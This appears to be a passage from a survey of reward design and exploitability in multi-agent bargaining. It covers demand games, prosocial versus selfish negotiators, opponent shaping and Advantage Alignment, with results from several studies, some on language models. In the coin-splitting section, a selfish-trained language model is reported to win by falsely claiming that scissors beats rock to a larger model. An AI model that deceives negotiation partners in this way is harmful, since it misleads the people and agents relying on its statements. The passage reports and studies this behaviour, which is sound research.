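Here w is the weight on the partner's payoff, so an agent with w = 0 is selfish. At w = 1 the reward is the sum of the two payoffs, so both players in a pair receive the same reward. Researchers often call agents with this reward prosocial.

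The Fehr-Schmidt utility already counts the partner's payoff positively when the agent is ahead. In that case it equals (1 − β)V1 + βV2, which is half the sum of the two payoffs at β = 0.5. When the agent is behind, the utility equals (1 + α)V1 − αV2, so a higher payoff for the partner lowers it. This negative term produces the acceptance floor, and a reward that gives the partner's payoff a positive weight w has no such term.

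### The split that each reward favors

An agent's reward can be its own payoff plus w times its partner's. If the two divide a 10-unit pie exactly and the agent gets s, its reward is s + w(10 − s) = 10w + (1 − w)s. When w is below 1, the agent still prefers a larger share for itself. When w is 1, the reward is 10 for any s, so the agents gain from closing a deal and using the whole pie but have no reason to choose 5–5 over 9–1.

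Rewarding the sum of payoffs favors no particular way of dividing the whole pie, which matters when agents train separately. On the 3/5/7 pie, suppose training on the sum produces 7–3, 5–5 and 3–7 splits equally often. Every pair earns the maximum total of 10 in self-play. If agents from different runs then bargain, a third of the pairs deadlock, another third leave part of the pie unclaimed, and the average total falls to about 5.8.

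Agents rewarded with the sum of both payoffs are also less drawn to the middle demand than selfish agents are. Against a partner that demands 3, 5 and 7 equally often, a selfish agent does best by demanding 5, which earns 3.33 on average, compared with 3 for demanding 3. A sum-rewarded agent averages 8 by demanding 3 and only 6 by demanding 5, so it starts by demanding 3. Its partner, which has the same reward, should then respond by demanding 7.

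A reward equal to either the product of the two payoffs or the smaller payoff favors an equal split. Moving from a 5–5 split to a 7–3 split lowers the product from 25 to 21 and the smaller payoff from 5 to 3. Two agents that train together on either reward have a single best outcome, and two developers who each chose one of these rewards would have good reason to expect their agents to be compatible.

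Training doesn't always reach the best outcome, though. Under the product reward, the best reply to a demand of 7 is still 3, and the best reply to a demand of 3 is still 7, so the 7–3 split remains an equilibrium. A pair of learners that starts near it can stay there.

The choice of reward also matters when the players value the pie differently. If each unit is worth 1 to the agent and 2 to its partner, the sum of their payoffs is 20 − s, so an agent rewarded with the sum prefers to leave its partner as much as possible. The product is still highest when the units are divided equally, and the smaller payoff is highest when both sides get equal value.

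### Yielding to a greedy demand

None of these rewards helps against a partner that always demands 7 of the 10 units, because under each of them any deal that leaves the agent something earns more than deadlock. Taking the remaining 3 earns 10 under the sum, 21 under the product and 3 under the smaller payoff, while deadlock earns zero under all three. If the partner instead demands 9 units, taking the last one earns 10, 9 and 1 respectively.

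A selfish agent also yields to a known demand, so all four rewards lead to the same exploitability when the agent can adjust to its partner: 2 on the 3/5/7 pie, 4 with whole-unit demands up to 9, and 5 in the limit when any demand is possible. The sum reward differs from the others only if the partner demands the entire pie. The sum-rewarded agent would then get a reward of 10 by agreeing, while the other three agents would be indifferent between agreeing and refusing.

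The rewards differ more when the agent doesn't know which partner it faces. In the running example, if a share q of the partners is greedy and the rest are fair, a sum-rewarded agent that demands 5 earns 10 with each fair partner and nothing with each greedy one, for an average of 10(1 − q). If it demands 3, it earns 8 with a fair partner and 10 with a greedy one, for an average of 8 + 2q. Demanding 3 is therefore better for this agent when more than one sixth of the partners are greedy, while for a selfish agent it is better only when more than 40 percent are.

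| Reward | Value of 5–5 | Value of taking 3 from a partner demanding 5 | Value of taking 3 from a partner demanding 7 | Greedy partners needed before it concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (w = 0) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 40% |
| Own payoff plus half the partner's (w = 0.5) | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 24% |
| Sum (w = 1) | 10 | 8 | 10 | 17% |
| Product | 25 | 15 | 21 | 32% |
| Smaller payoff | 5 | 3 | 3 | 40% |

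For any weight w, the threshold is 2/(5 + 7w). The smaller-payoff reward matches the selfish one here because no partner demands 3, so the agent's payoff is never larger than its partner's.

Suppose 30 percent of partners are greedy. The selfish agent demands 5 and earns 3.5 units per game, while the sum-rewarded agent demands 3 and earns 3. The two sides together collect 8.6 units with the sum-rewarded agent and 7 with the selfish one, so the sum-rewarded agent is doing what it was rewarded for. But every greedy partner gets 7 units from it and nothing from the selfish agent. The developer's agent loses the most just above the one-sixth threshold, where conceding lowers its earnings by about 1.2 units per game. The partners' developers also have a reason to make their agents greedier long before 40 percent of partners are greedy.

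A penalty for failing to reach a deal has the same effect as concern for the partner. If a selfish agent loses p units at each deadlock, it concedes once q exceeds 2/(5 + p). This is the formula above with p in place of 7w, because the agent's choice affects only a greedy partner, which gets 7 if the agent concedes and nothing otherwise. In this game, training on the plain sum of payoffs is equivalent to training a selfish agent with a 7-unit penalty for deadlock. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), language models acting as sellers bargain over contracts with 7 to 10 issues. They receive their own utility when a deal closes and a fixed penalty when none does. The penalty makes a seller readier to accept a poor deal, even though the reward doesn't include the partner's payoff.

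### Hidden values and cheap talk

Most experiments with these rewards use games in which the players value things differently, so a pair can raise its total by giving each item to whoever wants it more. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave two neural-network agents a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own private value, between 0 and 10, for each type of item. The agents took turns proposing divisions until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. The turn limit was chosen at random between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit of 10 one agent could wait for the last turn and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept or get nothing.

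Cao and colleagues compared selfish pairs with pairs trained on the sum of both agents' payoffs, and varied how the agents could communicate. Agents could see each other's proposals, exchange short strings of symbols with no preset meaning, do both, or do neither. The symbols were cheap talk, meaning messages that commit the sender to nothing and that the receiver can't check. Each pair's score was the share it achieved of the best possible joint reward, with 20 training runs per condition.

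With cheap talk alone, pairs rewarded for their combined payoff reached 0.99 of the best joint reward, while selfish pairs reached 0.75. The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol and randomly alternated in claiming everything. They did better when they could see each other's proposals. With both channels open they reached 0.87, and with visible proposals alone they also divided the value about evenly. Selfish agents could therefore bargain when offers were binding, but they didn't learn to use non-binding messages.

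Sum-rewarded pairs that couldn't communicate still reached 0.95, compared with 0.99 for pairs that could, so talking added only 0.04. According to the study, a simple strategy, such as one agent taking everything it values, may score surprisingly well on this measure. A high joint reward can come with a very uneven split, as in the demand game.

The agents' language also probably worked only within the pair that invented it. A separate classifier recovered the second agent's hidden values from the messages of sum-rewarded pairs 81 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance, but the first agent's only 26 percent of the time, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. In the one community of agents where a language emerged, the same first agent had partners that used symbols in largely unrelated ways, with correlations between about −0.23 and 0.27. Cao and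 colleagues didn't pair agents from separate runs after this training, but two agents with different codes, or two speakers, would probably lose most of the benefit of talking.

### Selfish agents in a mixed community

The same study tested how selfish agents affect sum-rewarded ones. One agent trained with a community of 10, of whom either 1 or 5 were sum-rewarded and the rest selfish. In each training episode it played one random member, and both updated. At test time it played only the sum-rewarded members.

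With cheap talk alone, a selfish agent in this position scored between 0.97 and 1.0, whichever role it played and however many sum-rewarded partners there were. The score was its own reward as a share of the most it could have earned, so 1.0 means it got everything it valued. Each member of a selfish pair bargaining with visible proposals got a little over half. The sum-rewarded partners were learning throughout, but this didn't protect them, because their reward went up when the selfish agent took an item it valued even slightly.

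The exploitation was worse in runs where each community member carried a name tag, which let agents tell their partners apart. When proposals were the only channel and only one member was sum-rewarded, a selfish agent moving first scored 0.81 without tags and 0.96 with them. With five sum-rewarded members, tags raised the score from 0.82 to 1.0. Tags let a selfish agent learn who would give way, so it no longer had to play one compromise strategy against everybody. The agents' internal representations of their partners clustered by the partner's type of reward, even where tags didn't improve the results. For sum-rewarded agents, the tags had mixed effects.

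This result is worse than the one-sixth threshold implies, because the greedy partner adapts its behavior to its victim. But the setting also overstates the damage in one way. A sum-rewarded agent raises the total when it gives away items its partner values more, and Cao and colleagues report the selfish agent's reward in these tests but not the sum-rewarded agent's loss.

### Prosocial and selfish contract negotiators

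Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained agents to agree on which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause was worth a different amount, positive or negative, to each party. An agent could score at most 12 points, which the study rescales to 1. Selfish agents received their own score as their reward. Prosocial agents received the same reward, but only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and both sides had a positive score. Any other deal gave them −0.5, which was also the reward for both types of agent when they failed to agree.

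This prosocial reward shares a weakness with the sum of the two payoffs, though it doesn't add them. In a demand game, every exact division of the pie would satisfy its condition, including 9–1.

Selfish and prosocial agents each trained with either a selfish or a prosocial partner, which produced four types, and the study then paired agents that had never met. Prosocial agents closed deals with strangers but gave away value. When a prosocial agent that had trained with its own kind met a selfish agent that had done the same, the prosocial agent scored 0.44 and the selfish one 0.75. Prosocial agents had scored about 0.65 each with their training partners. Selfish agents held on to value, but they lost deals when the two selfish types met. Only 59 percent of those negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 88 percent for the selfish pair that had trained together, and the scores fell to 0.42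 and 0.48.

The study also built an agent whose reward was the actual sum of both payoffs. It chose which of the four types to imitate at each turn and trained against frozen copies of all four. It reached agreement at least 86 percent of the time with each type and outscored both prosocial types, but both selfish types outscored it, by 0.66 to 0.54 and by 0.71 to 0.55. It followed the same opening pattern against every partner, selfish at first and generous later. The results against the selfish types match the demand game's prediction that a sum-rewarded agent facing frozen greedy partners will reach a deal but take the smaller share.

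People responded differently. Sunder and colleagues had 38 of their coworkers play three rounds against each agent and rewarded them for outscoring it. All five agents scored between 0.57 and 0.61, while the humans scored 0.39 and 0.44 against the two selfish agents and between 0.56 and 0.62 against the others. The selfish agents won more often, but over a quarter of their negotiations failed, compared with about an eighth or less for the rest. Prosocial training therefore hardly reduced the agents' own scores with human partners. The sample was small and included only coworkers, and the study reports no significance tests for these differences.

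### A selfish agent that learned to compromise

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that one selfish agent did even better with people. Their agents chatted with a partner in English to divide books, hats and balls. Each side could earn up to 10 points, and both got nothing without a deal.

The usual training method first trains a model to imitate human negotiators, then trains a copy of it to maximize its own points against the original. Chawla and colleagues argue that this produces a bad negotiator. About 80 percent of the human conversations end in agreement, so the imitator accepts almost anything, and the learner never finds out that a real person might walk away. When they paired such a learner with a copy of itself, it averaged 1.07 points, because both kept repeating their demands until the conversation hit its 20-message limit.

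The study trained six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three training partners. The reward was either the agent's own points or a "fair" utility, and the partner was the imitator, a selfish agent or a fair agent. About 100 people then negotiated with each agent.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Human's points | Joint points | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
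| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 10% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5% |

The selfish agent that trained with a stubborn partner produced the highest scores, both jointly and for the human. Refusing to compromise had earned it zero points in training, so it learned to look for deals that the other side would accept. Chawla and colleagues compare this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own interest end up benefiting others.

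No agent in the study trained on the sum or product of the two payoffs, or on the smaller payoff, so this result isn't evidence that selfish rewards beat welfare rewards. The "fair" reward was the Fehr-Schmidt utility with both weights at 0.75, which counts the partner's points three times as heavily as the agent's own when the agent is ahead and subtracts them when it is behind. The differences in the agents' own points also weren't statistically significant, and a fair agent had the highest average, 6.04. On average, the fair agents left people with more points and more satisfied than the selfish ones did.

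The result does count against the idea that an agent must value its partner's payoff to close deals. A selfish agent can learn to compromise if stubbornness earns it fewer points with its training partners. In the 3/5/7 example, this happens when q is above 40 percent, because the agent then earns more by giving way. Compromise requires giving up less in Chawla's game than on a fixed pie, since people who value different items can often both get most of what they want. In one conversation, the agent earned 7 points and the person earned all 10.

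The simulated matches show the risk of the fair reward more directly. When a selfish agent played a fair agent and both had trained with the imitator, the selfish agent earned 8.67 points and the fair agent 4.72. The selfish agent that had trained with a stubborn partner didn't press its advantage in the same way, and it and its fair opponent earned about 6.9 each.

### Language models with joint and moral rewards

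Language models start out fairly cooperative, but when Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with selfish rewards on three repeated games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, all of them ended up greedy. They then trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on the sum of the players' payoffs and tested them against the selfish ones. This is the most direct recent test of a joint reward.

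In the test game, two players divide 10 coins in each of 10 rounds. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. The players exchange one message each and then propose how many coins to take. If the proposals total more than 10, each player gets coins in proportion to its proposal. The best joint policy is to report the hands honestly and give every coin to the player that values it more. Each player then averages 50 per round because the hands change from round to round.

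Agents trained on the sum of both payoffs earned 49.9 each when paired together, almost the maximum. Two selfish agents both asked for everything and earned 27.5 each. When a sum-trained agent met a selfish one, it earned 17.5 and the selfish agent earned 50.6.

The partner's loss is large, but the selfish agent earned less than one unit more than each player in a cooperative pair. It took coins that were worth 1 to it and 10 to its partner, so most of the loss went to neither player. An exploitability score based only on the selfish agent's gain would miss most of the harm in this game. The proportional rule also prevents deadlock, so the experiment doesn't test whether sum-trained agents from different developers would make compatible demands.

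An agent that maximizes the joint payoff also depends on honest reports of what its partner values. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that had no training for the game and ran at a low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the selfish model began to come out ahead. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, which the larger model accepted. Agents trained with a reciprocal method from the same study, which teaches them to answer greed with greed, lost much less to selfish partners (26.2 against 30.0) but earned 41.6 with each other instead of 49.9.

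In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent rewarded for the sum of both players' payoffs has no defense against a defector, even when the game repeats. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned the small model Gemma2-2b on a version in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. One of their rewards, which they call utilitarian, is this sum. Under it, cooperating earns 6 with a cooperator and 4 with a defector, while defecting earns 4 and 2. Cooperating is better by 2 whatever the partner does, so an agent that learned this reward perfectly would keep cooperating with a partner that always defects and get 0 every round.

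Another of their rewards penalizes the agent only for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, so the agent is free to stop cooperating with a partner that defects. The study reports that its fine-tuned models learned the intended moral strategies, and that some of these carried over to other simple games. In the main experiments the opponents were another learning model and tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat never exploits a steady cooperator, so a utilitarian agent playing against it gets no experience of being exploited.

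Some moral preferences make an agent less willing to concede. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* fine-tuned GPT-4o toward *homo moralis*, an economic model of a person who cares about both their own payoff and what they would get if everyone made the same choice. The study weighted the two equally. It didn't run the 3/5/7 game, but the same preferences can be applied there. An agent that demands 5 would get 5 if its partner did the same, and one that demands 3 would get 3. If q is the share of partners who are greedy, demanding 5 is worth 5 − 2.5q and demanding 3 is worth 3, so the agent concedes only when more than 80 percent of partners are greedy. A developer who asks for a "moral" bargainer could therefore get one that starts conceding when 17 percent of partners are greedy or one that doesn't until 80 percent are.

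Training a model only on its own payoff can also lead to bad deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a model first learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then became less selective about the trades it accepted after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to a reward that gave zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss, and suggests explicitly penalizing losing deals.

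An agent rewarded only for its own gains can do well against difficult partners. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model rewarded for its own economic surplus extracted more than twice as much surplus as larger general-purpose models, and kept its advantage against hostile opponents. Such tests measure how much an agent can get from a partner, but an agent that scores well on them can still fail against a copy of itself. In Chawla and colleagues' study, the standard selfish agent averaged 5.58 points with people and 1.07 with itself.

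## Refusing greedy demands often enough to make them unprofitable

An agent that always demands 5 gets nothing from a partner that demands 7. An agent that always yields gets 3, but its partner then gains by being greedy. If the agent yields only some of the time, at the right rate, it still collects part of the 3 units on average, while the partner earns less than it would have by demanding 5.

### Conceding at random

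*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes accepting a bargain that seems unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. In its example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. A program that accepts 9 points while its partner gets 14 gives every other program a reason to ask for the same deal. Accepting 10 while the partner gets 11 avoids this problem, because the partner would have earned 12 if both had always cooperated.

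A commenter on the post noted that random acceptance can produce such outcomes. If the partner insists on 13 points for itself and 11 for the agent, the agent accepts with 80 percent probability. The partner's expected score is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, no more than it would get from the equal deal, and the agent's is 10.4, compared with 8 if it always refused.

On the 10-unit pie, an agent that sees a demand of 7 can accept the remaining 3 with probability p. The partner then expects to earn 7p, which is less than the fair share of 5 as long as p is below 5/7, or about 71 percent. More generally, if the partner demands x, has a fair share of f and receives a disagreement payoff of d when there is no deal, the condition is p < (f − d)/(x − d).

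| Partner's demand | Highest safe chance of yielding | Agent's expected payoff | Share of the pie lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 | 17% |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 | 29% |
| 8 | 63% | 1.3 | 38% |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 | 44% |

The partner's expected payoff is just under 5 in every row. At exactly the limit, it would expect the same payoff from demanding 9 as from demanding 5, so the agent should yield a little less often than the table allows, with a wider margin for larger demands. The limit also depends on what the partner can get elsewhere, as Yudkowsky notes. If the partner could fall back on another deal worth 2, and the agent still considered 5 the partner's fair share, the limit for a demand of 7 would drop to 60 percent.

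In the 3/5/7 example with 60 percent greedy partners, an agent that sees each demand and randomly refuses some of the 7s earns about 3.3 per game. Always demanding 5 earns 2, and yielding to every 7 earns 3.8. Compared with always yielding, random refusal earns about half a unit less per game but reduces the agent's exploitability from 2 to zero.

### Two sincere agents

Random refusal also limits the damage when neither agent is greedy but they disagree about what is fair, whereas two agents that never gave way would lose the whole pie. Suppose Company A's agent considers a 5–5 split fair, while Company B's agent considers 7 for itself and 3 for A fair, perhaps because B put more money into the project. If B's agent proposes its split, A's agent accepts up to 5/7 of the time, because it thinks B deserves only 5, and the pair loses at least 29 percent of the pie on average. If A's agent proposes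 5–5, B's agent accepts up to 3/5 of the time, because it thinks A deserves only 3, and the average loss is at least 40 percent.

The loss is the amount by which the two fair shares exceed the pie, divided by the proposer's demand. The two agents that measured equality in different units, with demands of 6.67 and 5, would lose 25 or 33 percent, depending on which one proposes, instead of deadlocking every time.

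In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets what the other considers fair for it. A would get 3 and B would get 5, so the loss falls to 20 percent. Neither agent can raise its own payoff by exaggerating its fair share, but it can lower the other's payoff that way without reducing its own. Another commenter objected that an agent that broke ties to its partner's disadvantage would always exaggerate, and added that even a small penalty for disagreement would stop it. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), formalizes Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it isn't being exploited.

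### What random refusal requires

The agent has to see the partner's demand before it replies. In the plain demand game, both sides move at once, so the agent can only yield to everyone at the same rate. If it demands 3 with probability 5/7 and 5 otherwise, greed is still unprofitable, but the agent gives up an average of 1.4 units with each fair partner. When 60 percent of partners are greedy, it earns 2.7 per game, more than the 2 it would get from always demanding 5, but when 30 percent are greedy, it earns 3.1, less than the 3.5 it would get from always demanding 5.

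In repeated play, an agent can make greedy demands unprofitable without seeing each demand first. If it yields in five rounds out of seven, a partner that always demands 7 of 10 units gets 35 units, the same as from seven equal splits. Yielding slightly less often leaves the partner with less than it would get from equal splits.

The partner or its developer must also be able to find out how often the agent refuses. In a single meeting with a partner that has stopped learning and knows nothing about the agent, refusing at random doesn't deter greedy demands, and it earns the agent 0.9 units less than yielding.

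How often an agent must refuse also depends on other developers' agents. If a fifth of the agents that a greedy partner meets always yield, and the partner can't tell which ones, the rest must yield to a demand of 7 less than 64 percent of the time to keep it unprofitable. If half always yield, the limit is 43 percent, and if more than 71 percent do, the demand is profitable even when all the others refuse. So when one company deploys an agent that always yields, other companies' agents must refuse more often, and lose more deals, to keep greedy demands unprofitable.

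### Tit-for-tat with learned policies

In a game with many moves, an agent may not see anything as clear as a demand for 7, so it has to work out whether its partner is cheating and by how much. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces an agent that does this, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which works in four steps.

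1. Before play, the agent trains two pairs of policies against copies of itself. One pair is rewarded for the sum of both payoffs and learns to cooperate. In the other, each player is rewarded only for its own payoff and learns to be selfish.
2. During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. When the partner's move differs from the one the cooperative policy would have made, the agent simulates many copies of the game from each of the two moves, with both sides cooperating afterward. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain from deviating.
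3. The agent keeps a running total of these gains and continues to cooperate while the total is below a threshold T.
4. Once the total passes T, the agent simulates again to find how many turns of selfish play would cost the partner more than α times the gain, where α is above 1. It plays selfishly for that many turns, resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating.

When a partner demands 7 units of the 10-unit pie, it gains 2 over the equal split if the agent yields and loses 5 if the agent refuses. Two refusals therefore cancel the gains from five concessions, which gives the same refusal rate as before, two in seven.

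Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the tit-for-tat agent in Coins, a grid game in which picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up one of the other player's color makes that player lose 2. Two copies of the agent earned 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. Against a selfish partner, the agent earned 16 points less than a selfish agent would have, while an unconditional cooperator earned 58 less. The agent's partner earned 33 points more by cooperating than by being selfish. A new selfish learner that trained against the fixed agent learned to cooperate, and both ended up earning more than two selfish learners did.

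One weakness is that the simulated gains contain errors. A higher T keeps the agent from punishing a partner because of noise, but a partner that knows T can take almost that much without being punished. A higher α makes cheating less worthwhile, but it also makes every false alarm more harmful. The same tests included a stricter agent that became selfish forever after any move its cooperative policy wouldn't have made. It earned only 2 points with its own copy because it treated harmless differences in play as cheating.

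A more serious problem for bargaining is that the method requires a definition of cooperation in advance. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all cooperative policies are interchangeable and divide the total in the same way, and they leave how to split the gains to other work. Suppose an agent that expects 5–5 meets one that expects 7–3 on the 3/5/7 pie. The demand of 7 fails, so the agent making it gains nothing for the other to punish, and both repeat their demands and deadlock every round. In games where an agent does gain by taking more, each would count the other's idea of fairness as cheating, and they could punish each other in turn. The cooperative policies don't have to maximize the sum, and later versions of tit-for-tat, covered in a later section, use one or several welfare functions instead.

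### Why ordinary training doesn't find refusal

An agent trained against a partner that always demands 7 learns to take the 3 units every time, as the Q-learner in the first section did. This is because taking them with probability p earns an average of 3p per game, which is highest when p is 1.

Refusing pays only through its effect on the partner. Compared with always yielding, refusing two times in seven costs the agent 0.86 units per game. If the partner eventually switches to demanding 5, the agent gains 2 units per game. A hundred games of random refusal therefore cost 86 units, and the agent needs 43 games after the switch to earn them back. A frozen training partner never makes the switch. (The patient Q-learners in the ultimatum game could learn to refuse because their proposers were learning too.)

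Training methods that account for this effect are usually called opponent shaping. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes LOLA, the 2018 method that started this line of work, as simulating one learning step by the partner and then choosing the agent's own update based on that step.

On the 10-unit pie, let x be the chance that the partner demands 7 instead of 5, and p the chance that the agent yields to a demand of 7. The agent earns 3px + 5(1 − x), so its ordinary gradient with respect to p is 3x. This is never negative, so the agent learns to yield more. The partner earns 7px + 5(1 − x), and its gradient with respect to x is 7p − 5, so it becomes greedier when p is above 5/7 and less greedy when p is below.

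A LOLA agent replaces x with x + η(7p − 5), where η is the size of the partner's learning step, before it computes its own gradient. The result is

3x + η(42p − 50).

The new term is negative for every p from 0 to 1. At p = 5/7 the gradient is 3x − 20η, so the agent learns to refuse more often if η is above 3x/20. That threshold is 0.15 for a partner that always demands 7. If the partner's learning rate is below the threshold, the agent still learns to yield, even though it looks one step ahead.

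LOLA and its direct successors need the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, according to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A company that trains its agent separately is unlikely to have any of these for another company's agent.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues' own method, Advantage Alignment, avoids simulating the partner's learning. It assumes that the partner is learning to maximize its own return and chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to it. The method is built on advantages, which measure how much better an action turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A1 at time t with

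A1(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier times k of γ^(t−k) × A1(k)] × A2(t),

where A2 is the partner's advantage, γ discounts the future and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative, and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

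Suppose γ is 1 and the agent has just yielded to a demand of 7 when it usually gets 5, so the sum of its past advantages is −2. The partner demands 7 again, and the agent has been yielding to such demands half the time. Yielding has an advantage of +1.5 for the agent and +3.5 for the partner, while refusing has −1.5 and −3.5. The modified advantage of yielding is 1.5 − 7β, so training favors refusal when β is above about 0.21. If earlier rounds had gone well and the sum were +2, the modified advantage would be 1.5 + 7β, and training would favor yielding.

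Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so the method never moves a pair of agents away from one. Two bargainers already at 7–3 therefore stay there, just as two at 5–5 do. Advantage Alignment can teach an agent to respond to greed, but it includes no criterion for which split is fair. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two players, which sums the same product over all the other players.

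### Results on splitting games

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a negotiation game in which two agents repeatedly propose how much of each item to take, and each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Ordinary learners bid high for everything. Agents trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated with each other, but the ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents were greedy with each other at first but gradually came to cooperate. They gave little away to a partner that always bid the maximum.

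Piche and colleagues, who ran the previous section's coin-splitting experiment with language models, used the method to train Qwen-2.5-7B. In a second game, which has no messages, two players propose how to split hats, books and balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players' values are public. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
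|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always greedy | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Always greedy | Always greedy | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Its own kind | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperates | 134.0 | 102.7 |

A partner of the Advantage Alignment agent earns 86.5 if it is greedy and 102.7 if it always cooperates, so greed is no longer profitable. The agent loses almost nothing by discouraging greed this way, since it earns about as much from a greedy partner as another greedy agent would. In the coin game with messages, a new selfish learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, whereas learners trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat it.

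The last row of the table shows that the trained agent takes more from a partner that doesn't resist, so it doesn't follow any fairness rule of its own. The method was also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended up greedy, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another open model, all three runs broke down. Training also requires the other player's advantages, which a developer has only because the other player is a copy or an older version of its own agent. Both studies use a proportional rule, like the one in the coin game, that rules out deadlock, so their results are better evidence about greed than about agents with different ideas of a fair split.

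### Shapers that exploit, and shapers that crash

An agent that can steer its partner's learning can also steer it toward an unfair split. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models to shape other learning models in repeated matrix games. In one result, the shaper's average payoff per step was 2.98, while its opponent's was 1.01.

Lee and colleagues found that a single agent could exploit an ordinary learner and cooperate with a copy of itself. They trained the agent's update rule, the procedure that changes its policy after every match, to maximize its total reward over many matches with partners that were often learning too. During play, the rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner facing this agent ended up cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds, while the agent cooperated in 16.4 percent. When the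 researchers replayed the matches with the agent kept on its final policy throughout, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how the agent's policy changed from match to match. Two copies of the agent cooperated in 99.8 percent of their final rounds, and agents from different training runs cooperated in much the same way.

The results in Chicken are the most relevant to deadlock. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Two earlier shaping methods, SHAPER and M-FOS, went straight. Lee and colleagues suggest they did so because they had trained only against ordinary learners, which can be pushed into swerving. The new agent, whose rule came from the prisoner's dilemma, didn't yield to them, and these pairs mostly crashed. SHAPER and M-FOS also had the two lowest scores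 in Chicken when each played a copy of itself. If two companies each trained a bargainer to hold out until an ordinary learner gives way, the two bargainers would probably deadlock over a pie in the same way.

### Committing before acting

Agents could also avoid incompatible demands by agreeing on a plan before acting. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, add two stages to each turn of a game. Every agent first proposes its own action, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone commits, the game carries out the proposals. Otherwise, all the agents choose their actions freely.

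In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, because an agent's commitment to cooperate binds it only if its partner also commits. Earlier schemes for conditional commitment required agents to reveal their strategies or source code, but this one requires them to reveal only their proposed actions. Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit and what to do otherwise, accounting for how its proposal changes the others' willingness to commit. If it can't see the others' policies, it estimates them from their behavior. Zhu and colleagues report that selfish agents trained this way earned more in several social dilemmas than independent learners, agents that could sign contracts to transfer rewards, and agents with a mediator.

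On the 10-unit pie, proposals of 5 and 7 would show both agents that their demands don't fit before anything is binding. But in Zhu and colleagues' design, the policy for free play reads only the state of the game and not the proposals, so an agent can't respond to a proposal of 7 by yielding five times in seven unless a developer adds that connection. Commitment also changes the incentives less here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where neither player would cooperate without it, because every exact division of the pie is already an equilibrium. A pair that proposes and commits to 7–3 is as stable as one that commits to 5–5.

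## Other-play: using the game's symmetry to choose a split

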